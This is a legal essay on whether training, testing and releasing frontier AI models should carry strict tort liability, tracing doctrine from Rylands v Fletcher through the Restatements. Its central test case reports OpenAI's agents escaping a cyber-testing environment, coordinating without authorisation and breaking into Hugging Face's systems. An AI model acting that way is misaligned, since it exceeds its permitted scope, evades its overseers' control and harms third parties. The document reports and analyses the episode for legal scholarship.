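# Strict liability for frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity

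## Fault, strict liability and how a frontier model reaches the world

Strict liability for frontier AI development is a proposed rule of tort law. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Under the proposal, a company that trains, uses or releases one would pay for certain harms from it, even if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. The proposal uses an existing legal category, the abnormally dangerous activity. The standard example is blasting with explosives, which remains highly risky even when the crew is careful, and which most people never do. Lawyers disagree about whether making a frontier model is enough like blasting for the same rule to apply.

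The ordinary rule is liability for fault. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care) is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Ramakrishnan would mostly keep it that way, but some other legal scholars favor strict liability. Renee Henson has defended it for catastrophic harm from AI models, and Gabriel Weil has argued for applying it to advanced AI.

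### What a plaintiff must prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. If the victim has died, the family or the estate usually can sue instead. No prosecutor is involved and nobody goes to prison. The person suing, called the plaintiff, has to show only that the necessary facts are more likely than not to be true. A plaintiff who succeeds receives damages, a sum meant to make good the loss. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment, so much of a liability rule's effect comes from what each side expects a court would do.

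In a negligence suit the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is seldom disputed in cases of bodily injury or property damage, because American law imposes a general duty of reasonable care towards everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. Duties to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress are much narrower. In Ramakrishnan's example, a customer defrauded by a negligently built AI sales agent has no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine, because the developer owed no duty to protect the customer's money.

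Breach means failing to take reasonable care. Juries usually decide whether a defendant did so, and they consider what the defendant could have done and what others in the industry do. If the defendant violated a safety statute meant to protect people like the plaintiff, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of breach. Ignoring industry safety standards also counts heavily against a defendant. Complying with regulations does not normally rule out breach, since a company can obey every rule and still be careless.

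To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it was the sort of harm for which the defendant should answer, a limit that lawyers call scope of liability or proximate cause. With AI, even the first, factual part may be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case in which a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

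Damage, finally, means an actual loss of a kind that the courts will compensate. A near miss, however alarming, gives nobody a negligence claim.

Strict liability removes breach from this list. Suppose a contractor uses the right charge, covers it properly and clears the area, but a stone still goes through a neighbour's roof. In negligence the neighbour pays for the repair because nobody did anything wrong, whereas under strict liability the contractor pays. A judge must first decide that strict liability applies to blasting, but then the neighbour has to prove only that the blast broke the roof and what the repair cost.

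Strict liability also simplifies causation. A negligence plaintiff has to connect the harm to the defendant's *breach* by naming a precaution the defendant should have taken and showing that it would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, the plaintiff connects the harm to the activity instead. That difference could matter a good deal to someone suing an AI developer, because the developer's safety measures are technical and mostly out of public view. It does not help a victim who cannot tell which model, if any, was involved.

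Arguments about AI involve several forms of strict liability, and blasting falls under only one of them, liability for abnormally dangerous activities. This form applies to anyone who carries on such an activity, whether or not they sell anything. Courts have applied it to people who store explosives in populated areas, and a similar rule covers people who keep wild animals. The proposal to treat frontier development like blasting therefore does not require a defective product or a tort by an employee, as products liability and vicarious liability do. Products liability covers defects in goods that a business sells or distributes. Lawyers often call it strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues more accurately describe it as a mixture of standards that varies from state to state, with some close to negligence. State courts have not settled whether software is a product, and the doctrine would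 probably not cover a model that its developer never sells or distributes. Vicarious liability makes employers pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. An AI model is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. Some scholars would have courts treat a model's conduct as if a person had done it, but Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual difficulties in that extension.

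### Why there is no single American answer

Judges made most of these rules. Tort law is part of the common law, which courts build up by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. The American colonies adopted it from England, and after independence each state's courts developed it separately. (Louisiana, with its French and Spanish inheritance, is a partial exception.) No national court has final authority over it. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that there is no general federal common law, so a federal judge who hears an ordinary tort case applies state law. The supreme court of California could therefore hold that training a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, while the supreme court of Texas holds that it is not. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect real divergence among states over AI, citing their very different positions on whether gun manufacturers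 are liable for mass shootings.

Legislatures can change any of these rules by statute. California changed one in 2025 with AB 316, which bars a defendant from arguing in defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not impose strict liability.

Each of the fifty states has its own case law, so lawyers rely on summaries. The most influential are the Restatements, written by the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, practising lawyers and professors. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, but courts often adopt its wording, and those that decline usually explain why. The volumes relevant to dangerous activities are from the First Restatement (1938), the Second (1977) and the Third (2010), and they do not all set the same test.

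### From the first training run to a stranger's copy

"Developing a frontier model" covers several different things, and a court would need to know which of them a plaintiff was complaining about.

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Training sets its numerical parameters, or weights. In the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of data, including much of the text on the internet. The resulting model has broad abilities but has not yet done anything in the outside world, and the most obvious danger at this point is theft of the weights.

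Later capability training makes the model more useful and often more dangerous. The developer may train it further on specialised material (fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Many of these tasks now require the model to act as an agent, planning and carrying out a series of actions on a computer. A model at this stage can therefore be running programs and using networks long before it has any customers.

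Internal use means running a model inside the developer's own company, for testing or research, whether or not the model is later released. Developers sometimes turn safeguards off during internal use to find out the most a model can do. Outsiders get no benefit from the model at this stage and have no say in how the company runs it, yet the model can reach them if containment fails.

Developers release models in two main ways. Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. Some customers are deployers, companies that build the model into a product or use it in their own organisation. The developer of a hosted model can screen requests, keep records, close accounts and withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. The developer then cannot recall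 the copies or see how people use them.

A July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, shows the practical difference between hosted and open-weight models. The company was investigating an intrusion into its own systems and needed to analyse a large volume of real attack commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried hosted models, but they blocked the requests because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which let it do the analysis without sending sensitive data outside the company. An attacker who downloaded the same model could also use it without a hosting provider blocking or seeing the requests.

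In the last stage, other people modify the model. Someone who holds the weights can train them further, attach new tools, or remove the developer's safeguards. Any harm that follows may come several steps and many months after the original developer's own work.

### Three test cases

A rule that looks sensible for one of these stages may look odd for another, so it helps to test each part of the doctrine against the same three sets of facts, one real and two hypothetical.

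**The internal-testing case.** In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers testing a powerful model that produces a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. The intrusion that Hugging Face had been investigating happened two years later and was of the same general kind, though far less destructive.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had left off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not intend the agents to do this.

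The best figures for the scale of the attack come from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that examined it at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they found about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another without authorisation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their review covered only July 7 to July 13, but that period includes the start of the core attack on July 8 and its peak between July 11 and July 13.

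OpenAI was slow to notice its own role. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. The company found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were behind the attack and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's July 21 statement credits its own security team with finding the anomalous activity, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. Both accounts could be partly right, since the internal alert was real but came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

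The harm was modest compared with what one can imagine. The agents gained access to a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and review more than 17,000 recorded events. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, though on July 16 it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. No physical injury appears in these reports, and the known loss consists largely of compromised data and the cost of cleaning up. This makes a tort claim harder, because tort law imposes only narrow duties regarding financial loss.

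Nobody has used the incident to test the blasting analogy directly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power, but neither demand was a lawsuit (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first suit on September 29. It seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The nonprofit wants an injunction barring OpenAI from unauthorised access to computers, under California's statutes on unfair competition and computer crime. It also alleges that OpenAI staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging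 Face hack*). OpenAI calls the case meritless.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights, and asks for an order to change them, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

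Much of Bonta's argument concerns fault. The complaint calls the attack entirely foreseeable because, it says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, the test environment was flawed and oversight was poor. A negligence plaintiff could use all of that, along with OpenAI's concession that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But negligence is not judged in hindsight, so the plaintiff would still have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have acted on those signals at the time and that doing so would have stopped the break-in. Under strict liability, those signals would be irrelevant. OpenAI has already said that its agents carried out the break-in, so the dispute would be about whether internal testing is an abnormally dangerous activity and whether the rule covers the kind of losses Hugging Face suffered. The internal-testing case uses the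 facts of July 2026 but leaves open whether the developer was careless, because strict liability makes the most difference when the developer was not.

In the hypothetical **hosted-model case**, a customer gets around a hosted model's safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital's computer network. Systems fail and patients die. Tort law takes this kind of harm most seriously, but a criminal's act intervened between the developer's conduct and the deaths. The developer also had the means to watch for misuse and a commercial reason to keep the service open.

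**The open-weights case.** This case is also hypothetical and ends in the same deaths at the same hospital, but the developer has published the model's weights. A stranger downloads them, strips out the safeguards and uses rented computers to carry out the attack. The developer has no account to close and no record of what the stranger asked the model to do.

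## From a flooded mine to the Restatement test

The American rule for abnormally dangerous activities grew out of an English lawsuit over a flooded mine. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir that would supply more water to their steam-powered mill. The site was above old coal workings, which had five vertical shafts filled with soil and rubbish. Thomas Fletcher was mining coal nearby, and his tunnels had reached the same workings. In 1860 the water broke through the shafts, ran along the passages and flooded his mine, which he abandoned.

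On the facts in the House of Lords' 1868 judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the engineer and the contractor had noticed the filled-in shafts and had not taken reasonable care over them. Fletcher sued the mill owners, who had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness. Shugerman explains in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* (2000) that employers at that time were not liable for the negligence of independent contractors. Boston, in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999), adds that Fletcher presumably could not sue the contractors either, because he had no contract with them. The other torts did not fit, because trespass required direct damage and the water had arrived indirectly, while nuisance covered offensive or recurring interference and this was a single flood. The trial court ruled against him.

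The Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court, reversed that ruling in 1866. Justice Blackburn held that anyone who, for his own purposes, collects something on his land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in "at his peril". If it escapes, he is liable for the damage that naturally follows, unless he can show that the escape was the plaintiff's own fault or perhaps an act of God. Blackburn compared the escaped water to straying cattle, filth from a leaking privy and fumes from an alkali works, and he thought he was describing existing law. Fridman (1956), in *The Rise and Fall of Rylands v. Fletcher*, sees him as returning to medieval ideas of strict liability.

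The House of Lords upheld the decision two years later. Lord Cairns said he entirely agreed with Blackburn, but he added a distinction between "natural" and "non-natural" uses of land, which he illustrated with two earlier mining cases. In the first, a mine owner owed nothing when water seeped naturally into the mine below after he had dug out all his coal. In the second, the owner of the upper mine pumped up extra water that ran down into his neighbour's workings, and he had to pay even though he had worked his mine carefully.

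Cairns could have meant that a use is non-natural when it brings in something nature did not put there, or when it is out of the ordinary. Later English judges chose the second reading. In a 1913 sentence that already contained much of the later American test, Lord Moulton required "some special use bringing with it increased danger to others" and excluded ordinary uses and uses proper for the general benefit of the community.

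The judges also had worse floods in mind. The historian A. W. Brian Simpson, whose work Shugerman builds on, connects the case to two English dam failures, one in 1852 that killed 78 people and one near Sheffield in 1864 that killed at least 238. Parliament set up a special body to settle the Sheffield claims, and the House of Lords insisted that claimants need not prove negligence. Cairns, then a barrister, advised on the payment of compensation, according to the 2003 judgment in *Transco v Stockport*.

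### American courts refuse, then accept

Massachusetts adopted the rule within two months of the Lords' decision, and Minnesota did so in 1872. New York's highest court refused to adopt it in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). A paper company's steam boiler had exploded and landed on Harvey Losee's property. The jury found the company negligent but cleared two other defendants, and Losee argued that those two should pay regardless of fault.

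Judge Earl disagreed. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote. In his view, a neighbour who suffers accidental damage from them is compensated by sharing in the general good and by being free to put the same things on his own land. Earl also pointed out that New York required proof of negligence when a fire spread or a person was hurt, and he saw no reason to protect property better than people. But he accepted an earlier decision that held a canal builder strictly liable for rock its blasting threw onto a neighbour's house, because that damage was direct. New York therefore rejected *Rylands* but kept strict liability for blasting debris.

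The Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *Brown v. Collins*, also from 1873, involved horses that took fright, bolted from a careful driver and damaged the plaintiff's land. Judge Charles Doe attacked strict liability as a relic of a primitive age that was out of place in an industrial one, though he could have simply held that driving horses was nothing like storing a reservoir of water. New Jersey followed in 1876.

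For most of the twentieth century, textbooks treated these northeastern decisions as the American position and dated acceptance of *Rylands* to the 1930s or later. But Shugerman went through the state reports and found that, from the mid-1880s to the early 1910s, 15 states and the District of Columbia accepted the rule, nine leaned towards it, five wavered, and only New Hampshire, Washington and Kentucky consistently rejected it. His definition of acceptance is fairly generous, because an approving citation was enough if no later case in the period cast doubt on it, and a judge can cite a rule with approval but decide the case on other grounds. Even so, the textbook account is hard to reconcile with only three consistent rejections.

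Shugerman argues that courts adopted *Rylands* because dams kept failing. California's supreme court adopted it in March 1886, after years of floods, a large dam collapse in 1883 and another deadly flood the month before. In 1889 a dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, gave way, and the flood killed more than 2,000 people. The dam held back a recreational lake owned by a club of rich industrialists, including Andrew Carnegie. Two months later the *American Law Review*, a leading legal periodical, recommended *Rylands* as the best answer to such cases. Ohio's supreme court, which had insisted on proof of fault a month before the Johnstown flood, adopted *Rylands* in January 1891. Pennsylvania's supreme court had excused a coal company in 1886 for the sake of "a great public interest", but in 1891 three of its judges changed sides and it held Carnegie's company liable without fault for damage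 from its coke ovens.

The Pennsylvania reversal is striking, but most of this evidence is about timing, and several states had moved toward strict liability before Johnstown. Shugerman considers urban growth, the business cycle and populist politics as rival causes but treats them as background conditions. At Johnstown, the club had rebuilt the dam without engineers and ignored an engineer's written warning, so evidence of negligence was easy to find. The lawsuits seem to have failed mainly because the club's corporate form protected its members' fortunes. Strict liability would not have solved that problem, although the public and the press blamed the fault rule.

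### Three Restatements, three tests

By the 1930s nearly half the states had adopted *Rylands* or a rule derived from it. The American Law Institute chose Francis Bohlen to restate the law, and he wanted a broader rule than the English one. Under section 520 of the First Restatement (1938), an activity was "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm to other people, their land or their belongings that even "the utmost care" could not eliminate, and if it was not "a matter of common usage". Section 519 made anyone who carried on such an activity liable, however careful they had been, to those they should have recognised as likely to be harmed.

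Bohlen had little authority for this. He conceded in an early draft of his notes that, apart from blasting, comparatively few cases supported the rule, but the next draft omits this concession. The official comments gave four kinds of example: blasting, the handling of explosives, aviation and oil-well blow-outs.

Fletcher won without proving that the mill owners were negligent. Boston points out that Bohlen's version of the rule added a requirement that no amount of care could have made the activity safe. A reservoir does not obviously meet that condition, because a competent engineer could have investigated the shafts and sealed them, so Rylands might have won under the American rule that descends from his case.

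William Prosser, who drafted the Second Restatement, thought that Bohlen had neglected location. He told his advisers that courts had cared less about whether an activity was extremely dangerous than about whether it was abnormally dangerous for its surroundings. He replaced "ultrahazardous" with "abnormally dangerous". He also replaced "utmost care" with reasonable care, because he believed that hardly anything except atomic energy would remain dangerous if people took the utmost care. His first draft, in 1958, had three fixed requirements, one of them an inappropriate location. His advisers objected that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere. Prosser could not find one definition that covered both atomic energy and a water tank in the wrong place, so he settled for a list of factors, though he told the Institute's members in 1964 that he did not like the result.

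Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) directs the court to consider:

- (a) whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
- (b) how likely it is that any harm will be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- (d) how far the activity is out of common usage;
- (e) whether the activity is inappropriate to the place;
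- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A single factor is not necessarily enough, but a plaintiff need not establish all six. Section 519 then imposes liability even if the defendant took the utmost care, but only for the kind of harm whose possibility makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, strict liability would ordinarily not apply, because the risk of explosion is what makes carrying dynamite abnormally dangerous.

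Factor (f) was controversial. Opponents argued that useful enterprises in particular should pay for the harm they cause, and one warned that the factor could be used to destroy strict liability altogether. Prosser said he would gladly drop it but could not, given the cases on Pennsylvania coal and Texas oil. A motion to delete it failed on a voice vote. In practice, factor (c) mattered more. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions and found that plaintiffs rarely won, usually because the court believed that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

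The Third Restatement went back to fixed conditions. Shavell (2024) dates its section 20 to 2010, though drafts had circulated for years. In the text Lewis & Clark Law School gives its students, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors use reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage. Both conditions are required. The first covers everyone's precautions, not just the defendant's, so a risk that would disappear if everyone else were careful does not meet it.

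The Third Restatement dropped the Second's factors (e) and (f) and its weighing of factors against one another. Factors (a), (b) and (c) survive in altered form inside the first condition. Factor (d) was one consideration among six and is now a condition that can defeat a claim on its own, which Shavell calls a serious policy mistake. The place of an activity no longer counts separately, but it can still affect the size of the risk, since explosives in an empty desert threaten few people. The drafters deliberately removed community value. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes their comment that value "is not a direct factor" and describes the old six-factor test as "spongy and indeterminate".

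The Second Restatement's six-factor test has not disappeared. Maine's highest court turned against *Rylands* in 1950, but when it later accepted strict liability in the blasting case *Dyer v. Maine Drilling* (reprinted by Open Casebook), it adopted sections 519 and 520 of the Second Restatement. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) also starts from the six factors, but proposes removing those on place and common usage for AI. A plaintiff's chances against an AI developer could therefore depend on which Restatement the state's courts follow, particularly if the developer can point to large public benefits.

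### England, Australia and India go separate ways

English judges kept *Rylands* close to its origins in disputes between neighbours, then narrowed it. In *Read v Lyons* (1946), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector working there. The House of Lords denied her claim because nothing had escaped from the factory. Strict liability therefore did not cover someone injured inside the factory, even by high explosive, the central American example of an abnormally dangerous activity.

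*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993) added a foreseeability requirement. Solvent from a tannery had seeped through the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The tannery was not liable because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills occurred. Lord Goff also declined to create a general rule for especially dangerous operations because he thought Parliament was better suited to do so. Statutes now govern much of the liability for hazardous activities in England, as an Oxford University Press teaching text notes.

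In *Transco*, a council's water pipe serving a block of flats leaked and washed away an embankment that supported a gas main. The Lords refused to abolish *Rylands* but held that piping water to flats was an ordinary use of land. They also treated the rule as a branch of private nuisance, so it protects interests in land and gives no damages for death or personal injury.

Australia abolished the separate rule in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), where a contractor's welding started a fire that destroyed another company's frozen vegetables. The High Court absorbed *Rylands* into negligence, but with a stronger duty for occupiers who bring in dangerous substances or activities. They must ensure that reasonable care is taken, and hiring a competent contractor is not enough to meet that duty. An occupier is now liable only if somebody was at fault, though Fletcher would probably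 still have won, since Rylands's contractors were careless.

India moved in the other direction. Oleum gas leaked from a plant in Delhi in December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, and in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* the Supreme Court announced a rule of absolute liability for enterprises engaged in hazardous or inherently dangerous activities. The rule applies without an escape or a non-natural use of land, allows none of Blackburn's excuses, and protects workers inside the plant as well as people living nearby. The court also tied compensation to the size and prosperity of the enterprise. But it awarded no damages under the rule and left the victims of the leak to bring their own suits.

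### Escape, land and software

Blackburn's language clearly appeals to people worried about computers. *Reservoirs of Danger*, an article on data security, argues for strict liability when "cyber-reservoirs" of personal data burst. A database resembles the reservoir fairly closely, because a company accumulates the data for its own purposes and the harm comes from its escape. The analogy would fit stolen model weights about as well.

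An AI agent fits this rule less easily. In the internal-testing case, the model can stay on the developer's servers throughout and only its commands cross to the other company, though people naturally say that the agents escaped. To find an escape, an English court would have to treat a network connection like the boundary between two properties. It would also have to decide whether running a data centre is a non-natural use of land. Cairns's own words might support that classification, but the modern cases make it doubtful. Even if Hugging Face won both points, its known losses were not damage to an interest in land.

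An English plaintiff would do worse in the hospital cases. When a customer misuses a hosted model, the developer's servers have sent answers to an account holder, which is hard to describe as an escape. In the open-weights case, the developer released the weights on purpose. The rule against recovering for death or personal injury would apply to the patients' families in any event.

American plaintiffs do not face these obstacles, because Bohlen's First Restatement covered harm to persons and belongings as well as land and did not require the parties to be neighbours. It also replaced non-natural use of land with common usage, which shifted the inquiry to the activity itself. Prosser brought location back as a factor, but he moved further from the escape requirement by striking the word "miscarriage" from section 519. He explained that liability remains strict even when harm comes from the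 activity's normal operation. A developer that publishes weights as planned therefore cannot defeat a claim just by showing that nothing leaked.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement covers only physical harm. The hospital deaths qualify, but in the internal-testing case a court would have to decide whether intruding on a company's servers and copying its data caused physical harm.

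## Risk that reasonable care cannot remove

Even when the harm is plainly physical, the plaintiff must persuade a judge that the activity was dangerous enough for strict liability and that reasonable care would not have made it safe. The Second Restatement's first three factors and the Third's first condition address these requirements. Lawyers call the danger that remains after reasonable care the residual risk.

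Residual risk is the risk that remains after an actor has taken all reasonable precautions and so is not negligent, according to a comment in the Second Restatement that Henson quotes. It includes risk that more extreme precautions could prevent. A blasting contractor could evacuate half a town before each charge, but no reasonable contractor does, so the danger to people who stay at home is residual. The residual risk must also be major, like the one the drafters saw in atomic energy.

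A leaking railway car produced the fullest judicial explanation of why the factor about reasonable care so often decides these cases.

### The tank car at Blue Island

On January 2, 1979, the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical used to make plastics and acrylic fibres, into a leased tank car in Louisiana. A week later the car reached the Blue Island yard, just south of Chicago, where a small switching line, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, was to transfer it to another railway. Employees there noticed liquid gushing from the car's bottom outlet, which had a broken lid, and took two hours to stop the leak. Local authorities feared that the whole load had escaped and evacuated nearby homes for a few hours.

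About 4,000 gallons had in fact leaked. Illinois ordered the switching line to decontaminate the site, which cost $981,022.75, and the line sued Cyanamid for that amount in negligence and strict liability. It won on strict liability in 1987. According to ELR's summary, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), the trial judge reasoned that acrylonitrile was so dangerous that shipping it past people's homes created a great risk of serious harm even if a spill was unlikely.

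The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 1990. Judge Richard Posner's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, ties the six factors to whether care can prevent an accident. Negligence law already gives people a reason to be careful when care would prevent one. Strict liability is useful when care would not, because a company that must pay for the harm regardless has a reason to move the activity, change it, do less of it or give it up. That incentive becomes more valuable as accidents become more likely and more severe.

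Posner's model case was *Guille v. Swan* (1822). A balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd trampled the crops while rushing to help him. He had to pay for the damage even though he had not been careless, since nobody at the time could choose where a balloon landed.

Posner saw nothing comparable in the tank car. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained valve, and nobody suggested that its chemical properties had caused the leak. He attributed the leak to carelessness, whether by the car's owner, or by Cyanamid, or by the railway that hauled the car north, or by the switching line itself, which might have noticed the broken lid sooner. The trial judge had found an inevitable risk of calamity in transporting large quantities of anything. Posner dismissed this as a truism, because "anything can happen", and asked how likely a spill was when people took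 due care. On the evidence before him, he considered the danger negligible.

He also doubted that strict liability would usefully change the activity. Chicago is a railway hub, and sending hazardous cargo around it would often mean longer journeys or worse track. Acrylonitrile ranked 53rd in hazard among the 125 hazardous materials that railways shipped in the largest volumes. The switching line's lawyer conceded that her argument implied strict liability for the 52 more hazardous materials, and quite possibly for the 72 less hazardous ones.

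The court reinstated the negligence claim, so Cyanamid could still have had to pay damages. The strict liability question was new in Illinois, so the court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide it. The committee that writes the state's jury instructions now cites the ruling in notes published by the Illinois Courts.

Under Posner's reasoning, the more evidence a plaintiff has that an AI developer was careless, the more easily the developer can answer a strict liability claim by arguing that care would have prevented the harm and that negligence law is enough. California's allegations about OpenAI's flawed test environment in July 2026 would help OpenAI in this respect if someone sued it in strict liability. But a developer has to make this argument without admitting that it failed to take reasonable care.

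### Whose care counts

Posner considered possible lapses by four companies, though the appeal concerned the liability of only one. He was less demanding when he discussed an earlier case, in which a petrol tanker exploded on a highway. He accepted that hauling petrol by road might be inherently dangerous because the highway has so many hazards that a serious danger would remain "even if the truckdriver used all due care". Many of those hazards are presumably other drivers, who are not always careful.

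Under the Second Restatement, a court may either count or exclude other people's misconduct when it assesses the risk that remains after reasonable care. The comment on that risk concerns the precautions of the person carrying on the activity, so a plaintiff can argue that misconduct by others is part of it. The Third Restatement's test makes that argument much harder because it assumes reasonable care by "all actors".

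Someone who attacks a hospital's network is not taking reasonable care. If a judge reads "all actors" literally, the judge must assume that the attacker behaves reasonably, in which case neither the hosted-model case nor the open-weights case happens. The drafters' account of blasting supports this reading. In a comment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, they describe blasting as causing harm "essentially on its own", without a meaningful contribution from the victim or anyone else. Ramakrishnan relies on similar reasoning from the gun-sale cases, where courts have attributed the danger to improper use rather than to the sale.

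A judge could read "all actors" more narrowly, to mean everyone who can be expected to take care, such as the developer, the hospital and the company renting out computers. Developers know there will always be criminals, which is why they build safeguards against misuse. Attacks that still got through would then count as residual risk. Section 522 of the Second Restatement gives this reading some indirect support. It keeps a defendant who is already subject to strict liability liable when a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct sets off the harm, though the drafters took no position on intentional acts, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016). That provision applies only after a court has classified the activity as abnormally dangerous, so it cannot settle the classification.

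The literal reading is more natural, because "all" would be an odd way to say "all law-abiding". A family suing over the hospital deaths would therefore have a better chance in a state that follows the Second Restatement.

The internal-testing case involves no criminal. The agents are not legal persons who could be expected to take care, so the relevant people are the developer's staff and the staff of the company whose systems the agents entered. The developer could argue that a company with reasonable security would have kept the agents out. A blaster cannot make a similar argument, because neighbours are not expected to build roofs that withstand flying rock. Whether the developer's argument succeeds depends on whether the agents can defeat the defences that a reasonably careful company maintains. If they can, the risk remains even when both sides take care.

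### Care, or not building the model at all

The requirement that reasonable care cannot remove the risk makes sense only if "reasonable care" means care taken while carrying on the activity. If it included abstaining, no activity could qualify as abnormally dangerous, because a contractor could remove every risk of blasting by not blasting, just as a developer could remove every risk of a frontier model by not training it.

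Negligence law has a similar limit. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs someone over. A court would ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip justified the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's testing and safeguards but probably not its decision to train and deploy a system whose abilities and goals it poorly understood.

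Negligence law can sometimes cover risk that reasonable care cannot remove. The Second Restatement says, in a comment Henson also quotes, that if the value of an activity does not justify its risk, "it may be negligence merely to carry it on". A plaintiff could use this against a developer, but she would have to show that training or releasing the model was unjustified even after counting its benefits.

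Many decisions fall between taking a precaution and giving up the activity. A developer can postpone a release, keep the weights private, or give a model first to the organisations that run critical infrastructure so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Ramakrishnan describes staged and restricted release as ways to reduce misuse, which makes them sound like ordinary precautions. Weil argues that the responsible course may be to withhold a model that could help with a bioweapon or a major cyberattack until safety techniques improve.

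Suppose a developer releases a model with the best safeguards available, when waiting a year would have allowed it to build much better ones. Which rule applies could depend on how a judge classifies waiting. If waiting was part of reasonable care, the developer was negligent and the plaintiff does not need strict liability. If waiting would have meant not carrying on the activity, the developer took reasonable care and the remaining danger was a risk that such care could not remove.

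### Weil's claim and Henson's hospital tool

Both scholars who favor strict liability recognize that residual risk is a difficulty. After a critic wrote that even Weil thought advanced AI "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition, Weil replied online with passages from his own paper. He regards frontier models as clearly outside common usage because training them takes enormous computing resources. Residual risk is therefore "the key issue" under the Third Restatement, and he expects it to be controversial. Weil believes the evidence shows that, even with reasonable care, there may be a highly significant risk of catastrophe from people misusing a model or from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. But he concedes that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not agree, and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial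 innovation.

Weil's main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI systems safe. Anthropic itself told California legislators that AI safety was a nascent field whose best practices were still the subject of original research. Weil infers that a developer could follow every best practice and still leave the public at risk. His argument resembles Posner's explanation of the ballooning case in *Indiana Harbor Belt*, where the technology of care was "insufficiently developed". That explanation is probably the opinion's best support for strict liability. But the immaturity of safety methods does not establish how large the remaining risk is. Everyone knew that balloonists could not choose where to land, whereas AI safety methods might fail rarely or often.

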